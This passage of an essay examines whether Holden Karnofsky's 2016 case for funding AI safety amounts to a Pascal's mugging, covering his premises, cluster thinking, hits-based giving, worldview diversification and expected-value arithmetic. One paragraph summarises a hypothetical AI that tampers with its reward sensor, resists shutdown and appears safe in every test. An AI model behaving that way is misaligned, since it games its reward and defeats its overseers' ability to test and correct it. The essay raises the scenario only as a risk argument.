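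None of these discoveries refutes the 2011 mathematics. Karnofsky referred to both of his 2011 essays when he explained what had changed, and he didn't withdraw either. The adjustment depends on how uncertain an estimate is and how widely the value of different projects varies, so he could keep the formula and still reach a different conclusion if he changed his mind about either factor.

Karnofsky had changed his mind about how common great successes are in philanthropy, which bears on the second of these, although he didn't make the connection himself. Early in its work, Open Philanthropy had looked at 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy. Karnofsky was surprised by how many were impressive, and by how often donors had succeeded without the rapid feedback he had considered essential. He doubted that people were only remembering the lucky cases, because a few of the largest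 foundations had produced so many of the successes. If great successes are more common than he had believed, a donor should use a wider prior and therefore discount a high estimate less.

### The argument as four premises

Karnofsky made the case for funding in two blog posts in May 2016. He organized it under the headings of importance, neglectedness and tractability, which were Open Philanthropy's usual criteria for choosing causes. The reasoning can be reconstructed as four premises:

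1. There is at least a 10% chance that someone will develop transformative AI within twenty years.
2. Transformative AI could do serious harm on a global scale.
3. Other funders are neglecting the problem.
4. People can do useful work on it now.

He concluded that the work was a risk worth taking for a large philanthropist. At first he mainly committed senior staff's time, because he wasn't sure Open Philanthropy would find very large grants to make that year.

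Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could qualify by doing the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, at a similar cost to employing people. It would not need to resemble a human mind. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. He considered that figure "moderately robust" and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would find a probability of at least 1%. Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as at least a 10% chance by 2036.

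Karnofsky relied most on discussions with three technical advisers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other researchers, they had listed the main abilities that AI still lacked. The list was not obviously long, none of the problems clearly required decades of trial and error, and the group's combined views suggested a probability of 10% or more. A survey of leading researchers had similar results. Asked when there would be a 10% chance of AI able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, they gave a median answer of 2024 and a mean of 2034. Karnofsky gave the survey less weight because he thought most people had answered without much thought.

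In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky expected the effects of AI to be good on the whole, but he worried that misuse or accidents could cause serious harm. Authoritarian governments or terrorists might use AI to develop extremely powerful technologies. An accident might happen if a system pursued its goal in a way its designers hadn't foreseen. For example, a system trained to maximize a reward might learn to alter the sensor that reports the reward, and then try to stop anyone from switching it off. If it could find this strategy only with extensive access to the real world, it could seem safe in every test.

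Karnofsky gave no probability for either kind of catastrophe. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident "does not have a high overall likelihood", since he expected people to take precautions, but that it might still be likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. This part of his case most resembles the argument he had rejected. "Not high" could mean 5% or one in 10,000, and a sceptic would respond very differently to the two.

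In 2016 Karnofsky thought that work on AI risk was still neglected enough to need Open Philanthropy's help. The year before, he had worried that the success of *Superintelligence* and a large gift from Elon Musk meant it no longer did. Only a few organizations worked specifically on reducing the risks, and they had little contact with mainstream AI research. Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. But he acknowledged that AI companies might do all the relevant work, which would make Open Philanthropy's efforts unnecessary.

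Karnofsky had long thought the weakest part of the case for funding AI safety was the claim that useful work could be done early. He used to expect AI to change so much before it became dangerous that early safety research would be irrelevant. That objection mattered less if transformative AI might arrive within twenty years, and his advisers had also convinced him some problems were worth working on however long it took. For instance, researchers could try to build systems that learn what people value or detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation. Even if none of this research proved useful, funding it might increase the number of capable people who understood the risks.

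### Did he rely on the far future?

Karnofsky compared transformative AI with events in recorded history and with the other causes Open Philanthropy was considering. Neither of the May posts uses the enormous numbers of future people that critics such as Matthews associated with the case for AI safety. Karnofsky mentioned damage that might be permanent, but he didn't multiply any probability by the number of people who might one day live.

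In the post on AI as a philanthropic opportunity, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy worked in an "expected-value framework" and was interested in "low-probability, high-potential-impact scenarios". The probability he had in mind was 10%. He thought the stakes were so much higher than those of any US policy issue he had considered that they more than made up for that discount. A development with a 10% chance of happening must matter ten times as much as a certain one to have the same expected importance, and one with a 1% chance must matter a hundred times as much. A new industrial revolution could plausibly matter that much even without counting its effects on distant generations. But this comparison covers only the stakes and leaves out the chance of harm and the chance that a grant would prevent it.

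Karnofsky had doubted for years that the value of future people settled what donors should do. In an email exchange that MIRI (2014) published, he reconstructed a typical conversation from around 2009. Someone would say they ignored GiveWell's recommendations because future people have value. He would agree that future people have value, and they would ask why he wasn't recommending work on existential risk.

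He was also unsure whether a future with vastly more people would be vastly better. In the January 2014 conversation, he compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it, where the dirt stood for present suffering. He certainly wanted someone to clean it off. Making the painting larger might improve it too, but he suspected that the improvement would level off beyond some size. His 2016 case for AI safety could therefore appeal to someone who rejected Bostrom's arithmetic altogether. When he explained his change of mind, he still rejected the claim that anyone who cares about future generations would be irrational to give to GiveWell's top charities.

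### His reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky addressed the charge by name in the first of the May posts. He recalled opposing arguments for funding AI risk work when they resembled Pascal's mugging. He repeated that someone who knows little about a question can't assume a probability is above some level just because people are bad at recognizing tiny probabilities. In his view, "I can't prove that the probability is very low" is not evidence that it is reasonably high. He then gave four reasons for thinking that his own estimate was different.

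First, Karnofsky and his colleagues had put a great deal of effort into predicting transformative AI and believed they had explored essentially every available angle. He admitted, however, that trying to predict it might be "an entirely futile exercise".

His second reason was that the investigation could have led him to a lower figure. The list of unsolved problems might have been longer and more varied, or his advisers might have given worse odds. He would also have thought differently if surveys had put a 10% chance much further off, or if computers had clearly been decades from matching the brain's processing power. This is the best of the four reasons because it answers his 2010 complaint that the arguments for existential risk charities would have sounded just as good whatever the facts.

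Matthews had also objected that nobody can tell 10<sup>−15</sup> from 10<sup>−50</sup>. Karnofsky thought that 10% was large enough for him to tell apart from other probabilities, such as 5%. He put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years at 5% or less, and gave the same odds to an extremely effective drug against many kinds of cancer. Without the investigation, he might have thought both were about as likely as transformative AI.

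Finally, he thought his estimate was unlikely to fall below 10% without at least another six to twelve months of work or some new information. This shows that his opinion was stable, but not that it was accurate.

Karnofsky came close to breaking his own rule elsewhere in the post. He wrote that a probability below 10% would have "no solid justification I can identify at this time", which, taken alone, is an argument from the lack of evidence for a low number. His advisers' estimates and the survey were some evidence for a higher number, so his case doesn't depend on this sentence, though it relies heavily on the advisers.

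Readers had no way to check what the advisers thought, because the advisers' discussions were private. Karnofsky wrote that he couldn't expect to be highly convincing in a blog post. The only way he could think of for outsiders to reach his view of the unsolved problems was to become technical experts or form close relationships with people who were. He was asking readers to trust his judgement of three fairly junior researchers who were his friends, although in 2012 he had held MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements against it.

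The advisers were not simply repeating MIRI's opinions. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky told MIRI that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often talked about how bad they thought its strategy was. In 2011 Amodei had not named AI among the main existential risks he took seriously. But Karnofsky had met all three advisers through GiveWell and effective altruism, and he listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. He was also sharing a house with Beckstead, who had argued with him about existential risk since 2010 and now worked at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in his change of mind.

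### If the twenty-year probability were negligible

Karnofsky wrote that AI risk "would probably still be a focus area" for Open Philanthropy even if he didn't believe the 10% figure. In the second post he said he would still consider it important enough to be a focus area even if the probability of transformative AI within twenty years were "negligible", though he wouldn't give it such high priority.

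Karnofsky would have kept funding the work even if the chance of transformative AI within twenty years were close to zero, although his main reason for denying that the argument was a Pascal's mugging was that this chance was at least 10%. These positions are compatible because transformative AI could still arrive later. He thought it might well be more than 100 years away, and he read the expert surveys as implying a chance of more than 90% well within 200 years. A donor who prepares for something likely to happen in the next century or two isn't relying on a minute probability. Open Philanthropy also supported slow work in other areas, such as immigration policy, and Karnofsky saw some value in preparing for less dramatic uses of AI, such as better surveillance.

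The remark does weaken the answer in another way, because all four of his reasons for denying that this was a mugging concern the twenty-year figure. Without it, he would have to rely on surveys he didn't trust very much and on a belief that research done then would still help people many decades later. His old worry about early research becoming obsolete would also matter much more. He could still deny that transformative AI was improbable, but it would be harder to show that a grant made in 2016 would do any good.

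### Which premise does each objection attack?

The charge of Pascal's mugging combines several objections, and Karnofsky answered some of them more fully than others.

| Objection | Premise attacked | Karnofsky's answer in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has any sense of the probability | 1: transformative AI within twenty years | At least 10%, or at least 1% with high confidence |
| Huge imagined stakes make up for a tiny risk | 2: serious harm | Describes possible catastrophes but gives no probability |
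| An important problem may not need more money | 3: neglect | Reviews the other funders and finds few |
| Nobody knows whether a donation would help | 4: useful work | Names research problems and the benefits of a larger field, but gives no estimate of the effect |

Only the first row gives probabilities, and a sceptic can accept them and still think the case is Pascalian. Someone might agree that there is a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 but reject the second premise, believing that its makers will almost certainly prevent a disaster. Another person might expect a disaster but reject the fourth premise, believing that nobody can do anything useful about it so early. Karnofsky's investigation of when transformative AI might arrive gives neither of them much reason to change their mind.

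The fourth premise could also fail if the work did harm, a possibility that had been central to Karnofsky's criticism of MIRI in 2012. He thought it "would be easy to do harm while trying to do good" in this field. Publicity about the risks might encourage exaggerated reporting and premature regulation, or turn AI researchers against the subject. He thought Open Philanthropy could reduce this danger by consulting researchers widely before making major grants, but he didn't estimate how much danger would remain.

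## Did Open Philanthropy and GiveWell keep to the 2011 argument?

Karnofsky restated his 2011 argument without the bell curves in June 2014, two years before he announced the work on AI. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) contrasts two ways of making a decision. A sequence thinker breaks the decision into questions, takes a best guess at each one and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes what each one recommends, and gives more weight to the perspectives he trusts.

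### A cap on shaky arguments

Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might improve the odds that humanity eventually settles space. The sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each, then discounts both estimates. He halves the vaccination estimate twice. He cuts the space estimate by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organization, by 80% because experts prefer vaccination, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccination one have a better record. This leaves a quarter of the vaccination estimate and one part in 8,000 of the space estimate. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's, as it easily could be if it counts everyone who might one day live on other planets.

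The cluster thinker does the same calculations. He counts the space charity's high score only slightly in its favour, because he doesn't trust the number. Expert opinion, the record of similar charities and the quality of the organization all favour vaccination, and he trusts those more. Under this approach, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

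Cluster thinking keeps the 2011 view but drops the formula. A cluster thinker needs only a rough sense of how "robust" each argument is, rather than numbers for the prior and the error. Karnofsky used "robust" to mean something like the odds that his view would stay the same if he learned more. However, nobody else can check the weights a cluster thinker gives to the arguments.

Karnofsky gave several reasons to expect better decisions from cluster thinking. One was that a single bad guess can ruin a long chain of reasoning. For example, Hanson had defended cryonics with ten propositions, each of which he considered 50% to 80% likely. If the probability of one of them should have been 10<sup>−5</sup>, his final figure would be at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky also pointed out that good forecasting systems combine several models, and that if one model differed from the rest by a factor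 of 10<sup>10</sup>, the people who built the system would suspect a coding error.

Wiblin objected in the comments that a cap can make a donor ignore real discoveries. Suppose a donor believes the solar system is all there is. He gives the space charity full marks for importance but still prefers another charity. Astronomers then find 100 billion galaxies. His decision stays the same because the space charity already had full marks, even though the potential benefit is now 10<sup>22</sup> times larger. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures come in the cases that matter most.

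Beckstead worried about cases where the arguments for an action are that it is normal, polite and company policy, and the argument against it is that it might cause a nuclear meltdown. He thought the possible meltdown should decide the matter even if it is very uncertain. Karnofsky answered that the cap on an argument's weight depends on how certain the argument is. Extremely uncertain arguments can matter only a little, moderately certain ones can matter a lot, and highly certain ones can overwhelm everything else. This reply is sensible, but the result then depends on where a donor draws the lines between these categories, and Karnofsky didn't say where to draw them.

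His own essay shows how he could come to give an argument more weight. He wrote that he had several times given too little weight to a chain of reasoning because he hadn't realized how much work lay behind it. One of his examples was the view of people concerned with the long-term future about which global catastrophes were most worrying. He also made an exception for new ideas. A donor could bet on an idea that seemed wrong under cluster thinking if the bet helped people test and improve the idea and didn't crowd out more promising ones.

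### A second attempt at the mathematics

Alongside the essay, Karnofsky (2014) tried to formalize the same thinking in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. He started with two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a business he knows little about goes public. He guesses the chance of that is 60% and lowers it to 50% to be careful. Both bets then have an expected value of $50, but most people would trust the first figure far more.

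His solution was to treat every perspective on an action as a separate model. Each model gives an expected value, e, and has an uncertainty, u, which measures how far that value might move if he improved the model. If the uncertainties follow independent bell curves, the combined estimate is

(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)

When there are only two models and one is the prior, this is the formula from 2011. Suppose the investor, judging by his own record, expects to lose $10 on opportunities like these, with an uncertainty of $10. If the uncertainty about the coin bet is $1, the combined estimate is a gain of about $49. If the uncertainty about the business is $50, the combined estimate is a loss of about $8. He should therefore take the coin bet and turn down the business.

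Karnofsky wanted to block the following reasoning. Somebody says that a donation might save 10<sup>50</sup> lives. A listener who feels too ignorant to give this a probability below one in a million multiplies the two numbers and concludes that the donation is worth 10<sup>44</sup> lives. He has gone from confusion to near certainty that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable. In Karnofsky's model, the listener's ignorance makes the calculation so uncertain that it barely changes what he already believed about donations in general. This avoids the problem with the thin-tailed prior of 2011, which required him to treat the claim as almost impossible.

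Readers found serious faults in the model. Beckstead supposed that one model values an action at 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and another values it at 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The formula combines these into an estimate of about 1,089, but the second model gives almost no probability to a value near 1,000. Yudkowsky had noticed the same kind of conflict in the 2011 charts. Karnofsky thought 1,089 was defensible because the first model's uncertainty was so much smaller.

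Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, found an error that affected the argument about the mugger. Karnofsky allowed two ways of combining probability distributions. Multiplying a prior by a nearly flat distribution hardly changes the prior, as Karnofsky claimed. But taking their geometric mean, as his worked example did, gives roughly the square root of the prior, which has a fatter tail and can have a much higher mean. Steinhardt, who had helped with the mathematics, agreed. Cotton-Barratt also noticed that the worked example reported medians but called them expected values, although a donor who maximizes expected value needs the mean. The combined estimate had a median of 961 and a mean of 5,289, and the most optimistic of its three input models had a median of 22,545 and a mean of about 156 billion.

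Karnofsky added a note about the medians and told Cotton-Barratt that the model, which he had offered only to clarify what he meant, was "very poorly suited to actual use in making decisions". So by 2014 his case against the mugger rested on his informal judgement of which arguments were robust, and he had no working formula to check that judgement.

### Hits-based giving

In April 2016, a month before the announcement about AI, Open Philanthropy published an essay by Karnofsky on "hits-based giving". He suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of the good that philanthropy does. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crops, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. A funder who wants such successes has to accept many failures, and Open Philanthropy was willing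 to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

Karnofsky had always been risk-neutral, so accepting likely failures was nothing new. A 10% chance of success is also not Pascalian. A funder who makes 50 independent grants at those odds has a 99.5% chance of at least one success. If each grant had a one-in-a-million chance instead, he would almost certainly see no successes and could never learn whether he was choosing well.

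His attitude to evidence had changed. In 2011 he had wanted more evidence before giving more, and had distrusted conclusions that defied common sense. Now he wrote that Open Philanthropy did not require strong evidence before funding something, did not defer to experts or conventional wisdom, and did not expect to justify itself fully in writing. It would sometimes fund a project that its staff's friends strongly supported and few outsiders cared about. He expected outsiders to see many of its decisions as "grounded primarily in speculation, thin evidence and self-reinforcing intellectual bubbles", and he admitted that these outsiders might sometimes be right.

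He had a good reason for looking at poorly supported ideas. Strong evidence takes time and money to produce, so well-supported ideas have usually found other funders already. A large foundation that insists on strong evidence will therefore miss many neglected opportunities. But neglect doesn't make an estimate more accurate. A funder who picks the most exciting of many speculative projects is especially exposed to the optimizer's curse, and the essay doesn't discuss how far to mark such projects down. It even recommends using a project's best plausible outcome as a rough measure of its importance, whereas under the 2011 formula a spectacular claim with little evidence was a warning sign.

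Karnofsky replaced it with other safeguards. Staff had to study a field deeply, or build a trusting relationship with somebody who had, and look for the best arguments against a grant. They had to consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the best. These are ways of reducing uncertainty, as cluster thinking requires, but readers can't easily tell from the published reasons whether they worked. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 for a study of how often hits-based giving succeeds.

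In a talk that Open Philanthropy (2017) transcribed, Karnofsky called hits-based giving "in some ways" the opposite of GiveWell's philosophy. The organization's later account, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious. It recommends sometimes choosing the safer of two options even if the riskier one has a higher estimated value, because the staff suspect that their models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. Grant investigators also forecast the odds of success and check the results. This brings back some of the 2011 scepticism, but for a different reason, since Karnofsky originally argued that high estimates need lowering even when the people making them are unbiased.

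### Dividing the budget

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (December 2016) set the strongest limit on the influence of any single argument. It explained why Open Philanthropy spread its money over several kinds of cause. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. For example, he estimated that campaigns against cages for hens could buy the equivalent of a year of a hen's life for about one cent, while GiveWell's top charity saved a year of human life for about $100. By these estimates, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, but none if hens don't matter morally.

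A donor who simply maximizes expected value might put everything into the campaigns even if he thinks there is only a 1% chance that hens matter that much. Karnofsky knew people who reasoned this way about the far future and would have put it first even if the arguments for it were more than 99% likely to be misguided. He objected that this left them no realistic way to change their minds. He preferred to treat every worldview he found highly plausible as having roughly similar expected value, and described his reasoning as probably "something along the lines of cluster thinking".

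He also argued from diminishing returns. He guessed that spending ten times as much on causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and spending a tenth of the budget on any of nine of them does one unit of good, while spending it on the best does more.

| Advantage of the best worldview | Good done by splitting the budget equally | Good done by spending it all on the best |
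|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 14 | 10 |
| 9 times | 18 | 18 |
| 1,000 times | 1,009 | 2,000 |

Splitting the money does more good only if the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepted that a lead of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. So if somebody claims an astronomical advantage for his cause, diminishing returns are a reason to split only for a donor who has already decided not to take the claim literally. Karnofsky's other arguments don't depend on the size of the advantage. He thought that if people with different values had to agree on rules before knowing which of them would be rich, they would want the rich one to share some money among everybody's causes.

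Dividing the budget keeps an argument about the far future from taking all the money, but it also protects that argument's share, because a grant for AI safety no longer has to beat bed nets in a direct comparison. The division does not show whether the grant will work. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, considered worldview diversification a fairly poor approximation to maximizing expected value. He suggested estimating the relative value of projects in different areas and moving money until the last dollar does equal good in each. Karnofsky had avoided this because he thought most of the numbers would be poorly grounded. Coefficient Giving's *worldview diversification* still describes dividing money among several worldviews, on the ground that none is clearly much better than the rest.

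### GiveWell's models

GiveWell moved the other way, towards explicit calculation. The 2014 essay describes GiveWell as still rating charities on several criteria, using something close to a scale from "poor" to "excellent". Karnofsky thought GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had been more useful for making the staff clarify their views than for showing which charities were best. These estimates have since become central to GiveWell's decisions. It now compares programmes by their estimated value relative to giving the same amount in cash to poor households, and its models include many separate adjustments for doubts about the evidence.

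GiveWell's treatment of deworming comes closest to the calculation that Karnofsky had thought seldom feasible. Follow-up studies of the Kenyan trial found that people who had received extra treatment as children were better off as adults. In its models of the early 2020s, GiveWell counted only 13% of the long-term benefit, a reduction it called a "replicability adjustment". Nearly all the long-term evidence came from this one trial, and deworming seemed to improve children's health and schooling too little to explain such a large gain in income. GiveWell therefore expected a repeat of the study to find a much smaller effect.

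GiveWell's number is a judgement of how uncertain the estimate is, unlike the rule-of-thumb discounts that Karnofsky had criticised in 2011. In the 2011 model with a prior of zero, a weight of 13% means the estimate error is about 2.6 times the spread of the prior. If deworming looked 50 times as good as cash on the unadjusted evidence, and all of its value came from later income, the discount would reduce that to 6.5 times.

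A formal adjustment was therefore possible, at least where a trial had measured an effect and other research could indicate its likely size. It still relies on judgement, because someone has to decide how surprising the result is. But anyone who disagrees can change the 13% and see whether deworming is still a good buy, which they can't do with Karnofsky's sense that an argument is robust.

### Did Karnofsky relax his standard?

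Some of the best evidence that he did is his own account of how his views had changed. He wrote that when a strange but important idea had failed to win acceptance, he now needed less evidence that people had neglected it rather than rejected it for strong reasons. He used to distrust simple, logical arguments with surprising conclusions, but had become more interested in them. In the same document, Open Philanthropy says that his growing optimism about speculative projects made him more receptive to work on AI risk.

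His reasons also supported one another. He counted the effective altruism community's early concern about AI as a major candidate for a "hit", which raised his opinion of the community and made him more inclined to believe its arguments, including those about AI. He acknowledged that his changes of mind had partly driven each other. His reasons were therefore not independent, and under his 2011 rule, several arguments count for much more than one only if they are independent.

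But he didn't relax the standard only for AI. Open Philanthropy also applied the hits-based approach to housing policy, scientific research and farm animal welfare. Coefficient Giving reports that it began funding David Baker's work on protein design in 2017, seven years before he shared a Nobel Prize, and that campaigns it supported won cage-free commitments from more than 2,700 companies. It also lists failures, such as advocacy for pandemic preparedness that led to little new public money. Coefficient Giving chose these examples itself, so they can't establish how often the approach works, but they make it harder to dismiss the approach as an excuse for funding AI work.

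Karnofsky could also point out that he had never ruled out long shots. In his 2014 paper on uncertainty, he wrote that donors who knew the relevant people and issues well enough could be justified in supporting charities with a very small estimated chance of success. He wrote this two years before the large commitment to AI, so he didn't invent the exception to defend it. But he was already leaning towards work on AI risk. He wrote elsewhere that month that he hoped to make it a priority if the lack of activity turned out to be unjustified.

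The defence is strongest for the forecast of transformative AI, because he and his advisers had investigated it for a long time and could have been led to lower it. The defence is weaker for the claim that grants would make AI safer. For that claim he relied more on the hits-based view that a funder may back capable people without strong evidence that they will succeed, and that view is hard to find in the 2011 essays.

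In 2016 he still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws. If people had little time to investigate, he considered it highly defensible for them to keep to something like his old standard and give to GiveWell's top charities.

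## Which probability matters: that of catastrophe, or that a grant prevents it?

Someone can believe that AI may well kill everyone and still think that a donation to prevent it achieves nothing. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked in 2026 how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. The blogger's own guess was about 1%, roughly the share of people with red hair, and the post argues that none of these numbers is Pascalian. A reader who works in the field replied that the charge could instead be about how much a typical person can change the risk, which may be vanishingly little even if the risk is large.

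The difference a grant makes is how much it changes the probability of catastrophe. In 2016, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at at least 10%, but he gave no figure for how much his grants would change the probability of catastrophe.

### The coin at the end of time

In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley turned this objection into a story, in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) In the story, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one in a bajillion chance that he is telling the truth, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When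 you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%.

Nobody would hand over a wallet after hearing that answer. The coin is dangerous whether or not you pay, so the only probability that matters to your decision is the chance that paying changes the result. Thornley concluded that defending AI safety work by pointing to a high p(doom) is an invalid argument.

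He still rejected the charge itself because he thought an individual's chance of averting catastrophe was high enough. His reasons were that events are still unsettled and that nearly everyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. One reader added that politicians are fairly easy to meet and already suspicious of large technology companies.

Being four acquaintances away from someone doesn't by itself show whether trying to influence them is worthwhile. Suppose you have a 1% chance of persuading the first person, who has a 1% chance of persuading the next, and so on through four links. Your message has a 1 in 100 million chance of getting through. If it always prevented extinction when it got through, it would save 80 of the world's 8 billion people in expectation, which is a lot for one conversation. But 1% is only a guess, and people who want AI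 to advance faster can try to persuade the same people.

Another reader thought Thornley had misunderstood whom the defenders were answering. This reader said the defenders usually want to show that society, or the US government, should act, and assume that a government could greatly reduce the risk if it tried. Thornley agreed that this assumption was safe for governments, but thought it "way too doubtful to leave implicit" for individuals. A large foundation is somewhere in between, because it can pay hundreds of researchers but can't pass laws.

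### A small share of a large effort

Tiny chances can add up. A further reply to Thornley imagined a huge number of deals like the stranger's, which together would certainly send everyone to heaven. Someone who refuses each deal because its chance of mattering is tiny will refuse them all, which saves some wallets but might send everyone to hell.

The reply works only if the chances accumulate. In the original story they don't, because if the stranger lacks the power he claims, every wallet handed to him is wasted. AI safety grants partly resemble both versions. Whether one researcher has a useful idea is independent of whether another does, so a funder who makes enough grants can expect some to succeed. But if nobody can make a very powerful AI safe by doing research in advance, all the grants for such research will fail.

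Yudkowsky had made a similar point years earlier, in the comment where he insisted that low probabilities define Pascal's wager. In any large effort that either succeeds or fails, he wrote, each added dollar adds very little to the probability of success. He would call the effort a Pascal's wager only if its overall chance of success was tiny and somebody used the size of the payoff to end the discussion. He said he would not take up a long-term project himself for a chance as low as one in 2,000.

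A commenter on the EA Forum suggested comparing the odds with the money humanity might plausibly spend. If humanity spent $70 billion over 20 years, that would pay for ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant had an independent one in ten million chance of preventing extinction, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%. If each had a one in a trillion chance, the chance that any of the $70 billion would prevent extinction would be about one in 100,000.

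Yudkowsky's comment also explains the 7% in Salamon's 2009 talk, which was an estimate of how much all the current work together would reduce the risk of extinction. A live-blogger had taken it for the chance of the world ending. Yudkowsky copied the steps from the video: an 80% chance that anyone would ever build advanced AI, an 80% chance that it would kill everyone without safeguards, a 40% chance that people would manage to build safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work would be the reason. The product is 7.7%, which the slide gave as 7%. On these figures, the risk of extinction would be about 46% without the current work and 38% with it.

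One of Yudkowsky's readers objected to the 30% estimate. The reader argued that a donor who accepted it would have to be 30% confident that humanity would survive with the organization they had picked and die out without it. The reader doubted that even Thiel believed this, since he gave the Institute only a small part of his income. Yudkowsky thought 30% was, if anything, too low, because hardly anyone else had been working on the problem. That is a reason to think early work mattered more than later work, but it doesn't justify a specific probability.

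### Elections, medicine and air travel

In a 2012 blog post, *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, Wiblin compared existential risk work with political campaigning. He put a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. People might think the chance is too small or the candidates too similar, but he had never heard anyone dismiss volunteering merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff.

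Wiblin guessed that a talented person who spent a lifetime on a major global risk would be ten to a hundred times less likely to succeed than the volunteer, which puts the chance between one in a million and one in a billion. If success means saving all 8 billion people now alive, the career saves between 8 and 8,000 lives in expectation. Someone who gives $5,000 a year for 40 years to a bed net charity that saves a life for $5,000 will save 40. So unless future generations count, the career's expected benefit is between a fifth of the donor's and 200 times as much.

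He also thought it would be odd to ignore all chances below some fixed level, because one person might then have to turn down a project that a group of 100, with about 100 times the chance of success, could take on.

In 2015 he described what somebody in AI safety might reasonably believe. Such a person might think that humanity has a 10% chance of creating a superintelligence within 100 years, and that people have a 30% chance of solving the safety problem if they work harder and start earlier. On this view, five suitable researchers working for their whole careers would raise the odds of solving it by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. As a check, he noted that five people would have increased the total effort at the time by about 20%. Multiplying by the 10% chance of superintelligence gives the five a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or 0.006% each, which is about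 one in 17,000. He compared this with the chance that an extra researcher helps find a malaria cure sooner.

One in 17,000 is 60 to 60,000 times the chances he had guessed in 2012. The two posts estimate slightly different things, and he offered the later numbers as an example, saying it was reasonable to think them far too optimistic. Still, such a wide gap suggests that neither estimate had much evidence behind it.

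An AI safety researcher may never find out whether an idea helped. Elections and medicine provide better evidence. Analysts can look at past margins to see how often a few votes would have mattered, and cancer researchers produce useful advances every year, as one commenter pointed out in reply to this kind of comparison.

Air travel is another example. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, the physician Gregory Lewis (2023) estimated that an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. A single precaution, such as a pilot's refresher training, removes only part of that risk, because a pilot who has skipped it may still handle the failure safely. People admire pilots who practise for emergencies they will probably never face, and nobody accuses them of falling for Pascal's mugging. Lewis concluded that a one in a million risk should not by itself prompt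 that accusation.

These comparisons show that people act on small probabilities when they have good reason to believe the estimates. But airlines fly millions of times a year, so they can see whether a precaution works. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, and nobody could count the disasters that a grant had prevented.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, Karnofsky said that anyone trying to improve the distant future should start by assuming that almost nothing they do will make sense. He thought AI was an exception because it seemed likely to come soon, so there might be things to do "that have predictable effects". This is a reason to expect AI grants to make more difference than most attempts to shape the distant future, but he didn't say how much more.

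### What would a tiny reduction be worth?

Some critics point to a different small probability. A reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* on the EA Forum argued that the Pascalian part is the chance that the future will contain septillions of people, which a high risk of early extinction makes even smaller. A 10% risk of extinction lowers that chance by only a tenth. But the reader is right that donors who rely on septillions of future people need to defend that number, though donors can also leave those people out of their estimates.

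Suppose that $100 million in grants lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. No study supports this figure. With 8 billion people alive, the grants save an expected 800,000 lives, at $125 each. If bed nets save a life for $5,000, the grants save 40 times as many expected lives per dollar, without counting anyone not yet born.

To match the nets, the grants would have to save 20,000 people in expectation, which means reducing the probability of catastrophe by 2.5 in a million. Nets mostly save young children, so a donor who counts years of life might want a reduction two or three times as large. Yudkowsky would have thought this calculation too modest, since he called 7 billion lives a "stupidly low number" compared with the people who might live in other galaxies. But a sceptic can follow the calculation without accepting any claims about other galaxies.

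The size of the risk still matters, because a grant can't remove more risk than there is.

| Risk of extinction without the grants | Share of the risk that $100 million must remove to match $5,000 a life |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40 |
| 1 in a million | More than all of it |

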